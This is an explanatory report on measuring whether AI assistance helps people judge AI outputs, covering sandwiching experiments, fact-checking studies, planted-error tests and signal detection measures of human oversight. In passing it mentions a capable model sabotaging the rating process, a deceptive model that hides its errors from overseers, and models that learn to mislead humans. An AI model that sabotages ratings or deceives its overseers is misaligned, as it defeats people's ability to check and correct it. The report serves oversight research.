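# Measuring whether AI assistance narrows or widens the gap between human and AI judgment

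## What is being compared

People who use AI systems have to decide whether to accept the output, such as a diagnosis, a block of code or an answer to a factual question. Other AI tools can help them decide by finding sources or pointing out possible mistakes. Building such tools is a form of augmentation, which means using computers to strengthen human judgment instead of replacing it. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* traces augmentation to Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could augment human intellect by working interactively with people on their problems.

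One argument for augmentation is that people must remain able to check AI systems. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their outputs, so raters who cannot tell a good output from one that merely looks good will reward the wrong outputs. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even after AI raters become more accurate than human ones. Human values keep changing, and a model cannot be sure what people want in a new situation without asking them. A capable model might also sabotage the rating process, which is a reason not to leave rating entirely to models. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that even a small speed-up of a helpful tool could matter if the tool then arrives before the dangerous capability it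 is meant to counter.

It is uncertain whether AI assistance will narrow the gap, because the tools and the systems being judged improve together. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* names the quality of the underlying AI systems as one of the two main limits on tools that help people figure out what is true (the other is how much effort has gone into building them). A better model makes a better assistant, but it is also given harder work, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models the chance of successful oversight as a function of both sides' capabilities. In its games, with AI systems in both roles, the estimated success rates fell as the overseen system became more capable relative to the overseer. Measuring the gap therefore requires measuring both the assisted humans and the systems they judge.

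### The quantities

An overseer is the person, or the person with tools, who must judge whether an AI system's output is correct or acceptable. Measuring an overseer takes a set of items and an answer key, meaning the correct answers against which an experimenter scores human and model judgments. Three accuracies come out of the same set:

- Unaided accuracy (H) is the share of items people judge correctly without AI help.
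- Assisted accuracy (A) is the share they judge correctly with AI help.
- Model accuracy (M) is the share the AI system gets right alone.

The assistance gain, A − H, is how much the help adds to human accuracy. The judgment gap, M − A, is how far the assisted human remains behind the model, and it is negative when the human is ahead. Complementarity means that the human and the AI together are more accurate than either alone, so A has to exceed both H and M. A negative judgment gap does not guarantee complementarity. If H is 80%, M is 60% and A is 70%, the gap is −10 points, but the assistant has lowered the human's accuracy by ten points.

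*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which the same design gave opposite results on two tasks. Participants saw an item and an AI prediction, then made the final decision. The interface, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same for both tasks.

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Classifying bird images |
|---|---|---|
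| Unaided accuracy (H) | 55% | 81% |
| Assisted accuracy (A) | 69% | 90% |
| Model accuracy (M) | 73% | 73% |
| Assistance gain (A − H) | 14 points | 9 points |
| Judgment gap (M − A) | 4 points | −17 points |
| Complementarity | No | Yes |

The hotel reviews show both the larger assistance gain and the worse judgment gap. Vaccaro and colleagues guess that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are weak at it do not. If they are right, an overseer loses the ability to use advice selectively at about the point where the model becomes better at the task than the overseer.

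### Doing a task and checking an answer

"Getting an item right" can mean doing a task correctly or checking finished work correctly. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people do a task, answering multiple-choice exam questions while chatting with a model. Jain and colleagues had people check whether a sentence from Google's Gemini model was accurate. H can differ greatly between doing and checking, even on the same material, and a result for one does not carry over to the other.

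Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives sudoku as the standard case, since a puzzle is slow to solve but trivial to check. But adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier, since anyone with the answer key can check a competition maths answer at a glance. An overseer working outside an experiment has no such key.

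*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which concerns university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks from unbounded ones. Substituting a solution back into its equation is a bounded check. Unbounded checks include deciding whether an exponential or a logistic law better describes a growth process, or whether a proof step is valid or only plausible. They take roughly as much competence as doing the work, and sometimes more, because "a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid". The paper also says that AI is most useful on exactly the tasks that have no easy check.

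Some evidence points the other way. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on difficult open-ended mathematics and had three of them check their own solutions step by step, with human annotators supplying the answer key. It reports that the models verified a larger share of steps correctly than they had generated correctly, and takes this as grounds for some optimism. However, a checker that approved every step would agree with the annotators on every correct step, so it would match the generation score without doing any checking. The models did better than that, but this does not make checking easy. Likewise, if 90% of a system's outputs are correct, a human overseer who approves everything is 90% accurate but catches none of the errors.

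Human checkers have trouble with realistic material. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people reviewing an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer. Participants who read the log of its actions missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

### The adviser and the system under judgment

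An overseer who has help may be dealing with two AI systems, one that produced the output and one that advises on it. Advice might help because confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding one. Searching a long program for a security hole is hard, but if an assistant points to a particular line, a programmer can usually tell whether the criticism is fair. However, confirming one flaw does not rule out others, and the overseer often has to decide whether the whole program is safe to run.

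The adviser and the judged system may be the same model. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, one model helped people answer the questions, and its solo score was the comparison. Jain and colleagues used two models: Gemini wrote the sentences, and a fact-checking model that searched the web advised the human raters. Their M of 87.7% is the fact-checker's accuracy at rating sentences, not how often Gemini wrote true ones, so a judgment gap from that study compares people with the fact-checker. Anyone reporting M therefore has to specify which system and task it describes.

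Using one model for both parts has a drawback. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that a model checking its own work cannot detect the errors it makes consistently, and an overseer who relies on that model for advice will get no warning about them either. Switching to another developer's model may not fully solve this problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to run a large literature review and an agent from a different model family to audit them, but caution that models from different families may still make similar errors.

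The assistance gain can also be negative, even when the adviser is good. One cause is over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong and so judging worse than without it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people verify AI-generated answers about a document. Explanations written by a language model made people faster than the document alone did, but also made them trust the answers more and catch fewer of the wrong ones. In medicine, The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an MIT study in which radiologists' accuracy declined when they used a diagnostic tool that outperforms two-thirds of radiologists.

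### Two meanings of "narrows"

Suppose an experimenter tests overseers on the same items with two successive generations of a model. The numbers here are invented.

| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy (H) | 55% | 55% |
| Assisted accuracy (A) | 65% | 80% |
| Model accuracy (M) | 60% | 90% |
| Assistance gain (A − H) | 10 points | 25 points |
| Gap without assistance (M − H) | 5 points | 35 points |
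| Judgment gap (M − A) | −5 points | 10 points |

Within generation 2, assistance narrows the gap between human and AI judgment, reducing the model's lead over people from 35 points to 10. The gain from assistance has also more than doubled since generation 1. Over the same period, though, the gap between assisted people and the model has widened, with assisted people going from 5 points ahead of the model to 10 points behind it.

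Both statements are true, and someone who quotes only one of them can make the same data look like success or failure. The link between them is simple arithmetic. Since A equals H plus the assistance gain,

change in judgment gap = change in M − change in H − change in assistance gain.

In the example, that is 30 − 0 − 15 = 15 points. If H stays flat, the gap shrinks only if the assistance gain grows by more than the model's accuracy. To keep the original 5-point lead, assisted overseers in generation 2 would have to reach 95%, which requires an assistance gain of 40 points.

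Which meaning matters depends on the decision. A manager choosing whether to give reviewers an assistant this year should care about the comparison with and without it, and 25 points is a large difference. Someone asking whether human oversight is keeping pace with AI should care about the change over time. The generation 2 overseers make fewer wrong judgments than the generation 1 overseers, 20 per hundred instead of 35, but they have fallen behind the model, which went from 40 wrong to 10.

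Real experiments show a similar pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Where the AI alone beat the human alone, people with AI assistance outperformed unaided people by 0.74 but fell 0.54 short of the AI. Where the human alone beat the AI alone, the combination outperformed the human alone by 0.46. A stronger model therefore went with both a larger assistance gain and a worse judgment gap. These comparisons are between different experiments and don't follow one task through several generations of models, so they make the invented case plausible but don't prove that any real trend follows it.

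The judgment gap also differs from the "oversight gap" in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is the oversight a research process needs minus the oversight people achieve.

### What a measurement has to fix

All three accuracies have to come from the same items, because the choice of items can reverse the result. On the full set of 1,918 sentences in the DeepMind study, the AI fact-checker scored 87.7% and the human raters 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it scored 60.5% and the humans 71.3%. Bowman and colleagues had each participant answer one random sample of 100 questions with the model and a different sample without it, so no one saw a question twice. But accuracy on a sample of 100 can be off by about five points by chance. Their difference on general exam questions, 57.2% unaided against 75.4% assisted, is too large to attribute to chance,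 but a difference of five points would not be.

The assisted and unaided conditions also have to be scored the same way. When Jain and colleagues replaced individual human ratings with a majority vote, unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 80.6%, though no rater had improved. They also counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, which is defensible but penalises cautious raters. An experimenter who pools votes in the assisted condition but averages individuals in the unaided one will find a gain from assistance even if the assistant had no effect.

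The comparison needs three arms: human alone, model alone, and human with model. Without the model-alone arm, a study can measure the gain from assistance but not the gap between human and model judgment. Most studies omit that arm. Of the 1,955 effect sizes that Vaccaro and colleagues collected for their 2026 analysis, only 171 came with a measurement of the AI alone. Across the whole collection, people with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.53), but in the subset with all three arms, the combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

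Finally, all three arms need to be run on more than one date. Jain and colleagues expect expert labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, which would make the answer key harder to keep trustworthy. The human baseline also changes. When they returned to the same pool of raters, who were more practised by then, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the form of assistance that had worked best earlier no longer made a significant difference. Reusing the old baseline would have credited the assistant with the 7.6 points that the raters had gained through practice.

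## Accuracy with and without assistance

To test whether assistance helps people judge a model that knows more than they do, an experimenter needs someone who knows more than the model. Ajeya Cotra proposed such an experiment in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts, who understand the task but lack some of the knowledge it requires, and that of experts. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the idea with medical advice. A language model has learned from more medical research than any clinician could read, but also from outdated findings and uninformed posts, and people with no medical training have to get only sound advice out of it.

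A full sandwiching experiment runs like this:

1. The researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than a typical person and less capable than an expert.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, using whatever method the researchers want to test. They may not ask the experts for help or use anything the experts have written.
3. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts check the results.
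4. The researchers revise the method and start again.

The expert check in step 3 is for the researchers. They want a method that non-experts could trust without that check, because no one can serve as the expert for a system that outperforms every human specialist.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of Cotra's proposal. Her version also lets participants retrain the model, but here they could only chat with it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. The model was a chat assistant from the AI company Anthropic. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams for school, university and professional students. The other was QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little to read the story, while the model had the whole text.

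| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone (H) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, pooled vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly (M) | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model (A) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, pooled vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, a person with the model was more accurate than either the person or the model alone, a result called complementarity. The size of the lead depends on how the researchers prompted the model. On MMLU, the judgment gap is −18 points if M is the model's accuracy when asked directly, and −10 points if M is its accuracy when it first writes 20 lines of reasoning and answers from the one that scores best.

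Only five people worked on each task, and Bowman and colleagues dropped the best one from each group, who had scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help. Those two did not fit the design because they already knew more than the model. Including them would have raised unaided accuracy to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY.

Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Overseers of a real system rarely get this feedback. It seems to have mattered little here, because participants' assisted accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

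With the model's help, average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, which was more than it should have risen. When the pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

### Deferring to the model and evaluating it

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, doubted that the participants had evaluated the model's answers at all. They went back to the chat logs and found that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in MMLU conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. A replication showed a larger difference (3.6 against 5.8). They suspect that participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise took the model's.

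A rough calculation shows how much that strategy can raise accuracy. MMLU questions have four options, so someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 57%, the unaided result. If the same person takes the model's answer to every question they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those, they will score just under 76%. The measured figure was 75.4%. The match is partly luck, because the model was probably worse than average on the questions people found hard and people's guesses were probably better than chance. Correcting for either would lower the estimate. Still, most of the gain could have occurred without anyone catching the model's mistakes.

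The chat logs alone are weak evidence, because people talk longer about hard questions whatever strategy they use. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference. Participants there could ask the model for a quotation and check it against the story.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that people would know little about. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. An OpenAI model had got exactly three of each person's four questions right when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. They gave their own answer first, then chatted with the model without access to any other source, and then answered again. Half of them also read an argument by the model for each option before the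 chat.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, an assistance gain of 16 points, close to the 18 points on MMLU. But the model alone scored 75%, so the judgment gap was +4 points, and always copying the model's original answer would have beaten the average participant's assisted score. With two options, guessing would score about 50%, so participants had almost nothing to add to the model's answers, and when they overruled it they were wrong more often than right.

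Reading arguments for both options did not significantly improve overall accuracy (73% with the arguments, 69% without). It did help on the questions the model had originally got wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and it covers only a quarter of the questions. In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer after the model had started with the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model simply changed its answer. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. This looks like genuine oversight, but it depends on the model contradicting itself when it is wrong. Recchia and colleagues point out that a competently deceptive model would not do this, nor would a model with consistent false beliefs.

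The second experiment gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers who had done well on a trial version of the task and paid them $17.50 a question. The freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of web research on each. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning. Half also got a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

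The list made almost no difference. People with it scored 73%, people without it 74% and the model 75%. This may be partly because the lists were poor, since experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to be useful to a non-expert. A separate group of ten people, who searched the web but saw nothing from the AI, also scored 73%. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored below 60%. With only ten people and scores this varied, the group's average could easily be off by eight points, so the comparison with unaided people is only suggestive.

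Unaided accuracy rose from 55% in the first experiment to 73% in the second. The participants were different, but the most likely reason is that the second group could search the web. "Unaided" means without AI, so the measured gain from AI assistance depends on what else the unaided group could use.

After researching online for 20 minutes, participants were also more confident in the model's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when it was wrong. The same happened among later participants, who earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who finds support for one of the model's claims may trust its conclusion more, even though the error is elsewhere in the answer.

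Neither form of help beat simply consulting the model. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had done so with human judges and a modern model that could choose which answer to argue for.

### The average over many experiments

Checking whether people are more accurate with AI assistance than without it is a weak test. As Steyvers and Kumar observe in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, someone whose adviser is more accurate than they are can pass by always following the advice, and then it is unclear why the person is needed. Complementarity is a harder test because it requires the person and the AI together to be more accurate than either alone.

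Vaccaro and colleagues applied both tests to the 106 experiments in their 2024 review, which yielded 370 effect sizes. People with AI did better than people alone by g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by g = 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human-AI teams, reports the same pattern in healthcare, where clinicians often do better with AI than alone, but the combination rarely beats both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

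The combinations did best where the human alone was better than the AI, beating both parties, as the previous section described. The kind of task also mattered. Where people chose between a fixed set of options, the combination fell short of the better party by 0.27. Deciding whether to accept an AI's output is a choice of this kind. Where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination beat the better party by 0.19, though with only 34 effect sizes the true difference could be zero. Explanations and confidence scores, which designers of AI advice have put a lot of work into, made no significant difference.

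The review is a limited guide to the present. Its experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they include no newer AI systems. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned subtasks to the AI and the human in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but too uncertain to support a conclusion.

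In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the average is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. They recoded all 74 papers behind the review. In the typical study, a participant judged about 30 items in one session and never found out which judgments were right. Only ten papers had conditions that showed participants the correct answers. When people got both AI explanations and correct answers, the combination tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone (g = 0.30, with an interval that includes zero). When they got explanations but no answers, it clearly did worse (g = −0.31).

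People plausibly need to see an explanation fail a few times before they know how far to trust the next one. But as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, none of these studies deliberately varied feedback, so something else about the studies that offered it may explain the difference. If feedback is what makes assistance work, the finding is discouraging for oversight of AI systems, where people most need help on items nobody knows the answer to.

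### Sending people only the uncertain items

If people help mainly on items where they are better than the AI, one could find those items and give people only those. Jain and colleagues did this with 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written in reply to real users. Three trained fact-checkers checked each sentence to provide the answer key.

The AI fact-checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence. They took the most common verdict as its answer, and the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence. This confidence was a fairly good guide to how often the fact-checker was right.

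Jain and colleagues recruited 475 online workers as human raters, without selecting them for fact-checking skill, and allowed them to search the web. The raters were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate, 71.3% to 60.5%, on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Using the raters' majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the other 1,638 gave 89.3% accuracy overall, a small but statistically significant improvement on the AI's 87.7%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured this improvement, so the measured gain will be somewhat too large.

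They next asked whether an assistant could help people on the sentences where it was less accurate than people were. They compared ten conditions, with about 72 different people in each. One group had no assistance. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third also saw the quotations it had selected from them as evidence. Six groups saw some mixture of its reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", in which two write-ups argued for opposite verdicts.

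Only one of the nine forms of assistance raised accuracy significantly, and that was search results with evidence, which took raters from 67.3% to 73.3%. Debate came last, at 64.9%. It involved twice as much text as any other form, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people stopped reading. Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was correct shows why the fuller displays did so little:

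| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences. Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict gained 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong, which left them worse than chance on the AI's mistakes. They over-relied on the AI even though the screen warned them in several places that it could be misleading. Offering to double their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy did not reduce this over-reliance. Raters who saw only the evidence had to reach a conclusion themselves. They did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong, perhaps because the AI can find a useful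 source and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

If the effects in the table also held for sentences where the AI is right more often, raters who saw the verdict would be more accurate than those who saw only the evidence once the AI was right on more than about 74% of items. Above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than either group. Raters who saw the verdict would therefore be the most accurate only in the narrow range between about 74% and 76%.

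The case for evidence-only assistance is weaker than it looks in the table. With nine comparisons, there is roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one "significant" result even if none of the nine aids works. When Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison with the bonus for accuracy, the evidence group was ahead by 3.5 points, which was not significant. Every kind of assistance also made raters slower.

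### Practice

Jain and colleagues ran the evidence condition again with 264 people to get enough votes per sentence for a majority. Individuals scored 75.1% on the 280 sentences, and the majority vote scored 84.5%. Combining that vote with the AI's verdicts on the remaining sentences gave the study's best result, 91.3%.

Practice, rather than the evidence, may explain some or all of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The researchers had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the raters had practised, while the 89.3% came from the original, less practised group.

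A later wave allows a fairer comparison because it tested assisted and unaided conditions side by side with the same experienced pool. Unaided individuals now scored 82.7% on the full set. On the 280 uncertain sentences they scored 74.1%, higher than unaided raters had scored before. Combined with the AI, the unaided majority vote was 90.3% accurate and the vote with evidence 90.5%, so the benefit of evidence had almost disappeared. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its confidence, now reduced their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

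So perhaps half of the two-point rise came from having better raters. This doesn't show that individual people improved, since the pool was open and the weaker raters may have left. We can't tell from the majority votes either, because Jain and colleagues report the unaided vote in the first wave as both 80.6% and 84.7%, against 85.8% in the last wave.

Under either explanation, an assistant that helps novices can hold back experienced people, and a test on novices will not show this. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" for this reason.

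### Team accuracy and human accuracy

The study's best result, 91.3%, is higher than the accuracy of the people alone and of the AI alone, so the system as a whole achieved complementarity. But this figure does not measure A, the accuracy of assisted people on the full set of items. When people rated all 1,918 sentences with assistance in the last wave, they were less accurate than the AI, which scored 87.7%, so the judgment gap was positive.

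Both can be true because people judged only 280 of the sentences. For a system of this kind,

team accuracy = (1 − r) × C + r × P,

where r is the share of items that go to people, C is the AI's accuracy on the items it keeps and P is people's accuracy on the items they get. Here r is 14.6%, C works out at 92.4% and P was 84.5%, which gives 91.2%, the reported figure give or take rounding. An extra point of human accuracy adds only 0.15 points to the team's. If the raters had tossed coins, the team would have scored about 86%, and if they had made no mistakes at all, 93.5%. Everything people could possibly contribute, from nothing to perfection, fits into seven points.

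Team accuracy can therefore rise while human judgment gets worse. Suppose a better fact-checker kept 95% of the sentences and got 96% of them right, and the rest were so hard that people got only 70% right. The team would score 94.7%, which is better than in the actual study, but people would be less accurate than before and would judge a third as many sentences. That is a good result for fact-checking, but the 94.7% is little evidence of whether people can still oversee the fact-checker. Assessing that also requires r, P and the rate at which people catch the AI's errors.

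About three-quarters of the remaining errors were also in sentences that no person checked. At 91.3% accuracy, the system misjudged about 167 of the 1,918 sentences, and around 125 of those were among the 1,638 that the AI judged alone. Better raters or better assistance would not catch these errors. Nor would the confidence score, which measures how often the fact-checker gives the same answer and so will be high for any mistake it makes consistently. Finding these errors would require people to check a sample of the sentences with high confidence scores.

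## Detecting known errors

An overseer can score well by approving everything, so a test of oversight has to count the errors that people catch. The experimenter must therefore know where the errors are. That is difficult when the model may know more than the available experts, because the experts could overlook the same mistakes as everyone else.

### Where known errors come from

One solution is for the experimenter to plant an error in an output and record it, so they don't have to know more than the model to identify it. OpenAI did this with computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and explained each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also ran an AI critic on the altered code, and were supposed to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three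 attempts.

In mathematics and programming, a computer can sometimes determine which answers are correct. A proof checker can confirm every step of a proof written in a formal language, and tests can reveal that a program gives wrong results. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, scored programs with an average of 34 tests per problem. But a program can pass all its tests and still be faulty, and a valid proof may prove the wrong statement. These methods also can't check most of the work that people oversee, because it has no formal specification.

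Errors also come to light over time, for instance when users report a bug or a journal retracts a paper. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) mentions a benchmark called SPOT that uses real errors from papers that were later corrected or retracted. These errors occurred naturally, but a collection of them includes only those that somebody eventually noticed. Outcomes also depend on luck. An event with a 90% chance fails to happen one time in ten, so a forecast that turned out wrong may still have been good.

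An experimenter can also withhold from the judge a resource that the answer key's writers had. Wen and colleagues did this with the QuALITY reading test. Several readers with no time limit had settled the correct answers, but the judges had three minutes per question. The results show how people cope with too little time, but they may not apply to work people don't understand, where extra time might not help.

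### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Experimenters can plant errors in almost any kind of work, but if a model's own errors are harder to spot than the planted ones, the test will overestimate how well people catch the model's errors.

McAleese and colleagues examined this with two sets of faulty code, one containing the planted bugs and the other containing natural bugs that a human rater had already noticed in ChatGPT's answers. The natural set was easy by construction, because it left out every bug that the raters had missed. The planted bugs were harder for people to spot and more severe on average, but this doesn't necessarily mean that planting makes for a demanding test.

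The choice of bug set also affected the results. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to point out problems in code. Contractors preferred AI-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural bugs. One possible reason is that CriticGPT had trained mostly on planted bugs. Another is that the natural set favoured people, since a person had already found every bug in it.

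In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used language models to plant errors in papers from eight scientific fields and tested AI reviewers on them. They warn that the models may plant the kinds of mistake that other models easily notice. This would make AI reviewers look better than they are at finding the errors that matter to human experts.

Experimenters partly control how hard planted errors are to detect. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes a first set of errors, planted in psychology papers, that was so easy that current models caught almost all. Making a harder set required deleting information from the papers as well as inserting mistakes. Ebadian and colleagues likewise removed items that several models had already solved. A catch rate therefore depends on both how the experimenter chose the errors and how good the reviewer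 is.

Some planted errors are not actually errors. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of theirs by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. If the same share of the whole set were valid, a reviewer who flagged every valid error and nothing else would score only about 82%.

Litvak suggests a way to correct for the difference between planted and natural errors. If a reviewer catches 10% of the planted errors of some kind, there are probably about ten times as many natural errors of that kind as the reviewer finds. The experimenter could use these estimates to give common kinds of error more weight. But some of the reviewer's flags will be false, which makes the estimates less accurate. The method also fails for any kind of error that no reviewer catches, because there is no count to scale up.

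### Hits and false alarms

A reviewer can catch more errors by flagging more outputs, whether sound or flawed. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates this from a real improvement by using two rates. The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs flagged. The miss rate is 100% minus the hit rate.

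In the simplest version of the theory, every output gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Flawed outputs seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, while a better eye for errors moves the two groups apart. The distance between them, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

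where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones.

Suppose an AI assistant raises reviewers' hit rate from 80% to 90% and their false-alarm rate from 30% to 46%. Their d′ is 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37 without the assistant and 1.282 + 0.100 = 1.38 with it, so they flag more outputs but are no better at telling sound ones from flawed ones. If 20 of every 100 outputs contain an error, they catch two more errors and wrongly reject about 13 more sound outputs. That may be worthwhile if a missed error does serious harm, but a manager could have got much the same result by telling the reviewers to be stricter.

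The reliability of a flag also depends on the number of false alarms. If a reviewer catches 44% of errors and flags 10% of sound outputs, about 59% of the flags will be correct when a quarter of the outputs contain an error, but only about 19% will be when one in twenty does. Experimenters usually plant errors in more than one in twenty outputs to avoid needing thousands of items, which makes flags look more trustworthy than they would be in normal work.

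### Errors that escape

Even a reviewer with a high d′ may let many errors through if the model makes enough of them. The escape rate, the share of all outputs that contain an error and are nevertheless approved, takes the model's error rate into account:

escape rate = error rate × miss rate.

Here is an invented case with a model and its successor.

| Per 100 outputs | First model | Successor |
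|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an error | 20 | 5 |
| Share of errors that reviewers miss | 40% | 80% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 12 | 1 |
| Errors that escape | 8 | 4 |

The escape rate halves, so users are better off, but only because the model improved. The reviewers have become much worse at catching its errors. If they still missed only 40%, two errors would escape instead of four. Their work has also become less worthwhile. If they wrongly reject 10% of sound outputs throughout, they catch 12 errors and reject eight sound outputs in the first case, but catch one error and reject nine or ten sound outputs in the second. On these figures, d′ falls from 1.53 to 0.44.

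Reviewers can miss a larger share of a new model's errors without having lost any skill. Suppose the first model made 15 easy errors and five hard ones, and reviewers caught 11 of the easy ones and one of the hard ones. If its successor makes only the five hard errors and reviewers still catch one, the miss rate rises from 40% to 80%, although reviewers are as good at catching each kind of error as before. An experimenter who planted the same errors in both models' outputs would have found no change. A fixed set of planted errors can track reviewers' skill, but testing whether they can still oversee a particular model requires that model's own errors.

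For the same reason, multiplying a model's natural error rate by the miss rate for planted errors is risky. The result is the escape rate, the rate at which errors go unnoticed, only if people miss natural and planted errors equally often. The formula also gives a typo the same weight as a fatal dose, so the escape rate could fall even as serious harm increases.

### How well people catch errors

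In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI system's advice and measured how often experts noticed. The system rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, recorded how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. They knew the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed some of its scores by at least two points.

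After discarding eight doubtful cases, the researchers had 26 planted errors. The experts caught 44% of them, meaning they clearly disagreed with the AI's score, and disagreed with 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of 1.13. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. They caught larger errors more often, with rates of 29% for two-point errors, 41% for three-point errors and 55% for four-point errors.

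Dong and colleagues also calculated a measure that doesn't depend on the cutoff for "clearly disagreeing". When a randomly chosen planted error is compared with a randomly chosen correct score, the experts agreed less with the planted error 77% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%. A d′ of 1.13 implies 79%, so the two measures are consistent.

The experts revised only 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. On planted errors, keeping their own rating was often the right response. Where the researchers had left the AI's score alone, the average distance between the experts' ratings and the answer key fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's advice. But no group rated the videos a second time without the AI, so some of this improvement may come from simply watching and rating again.

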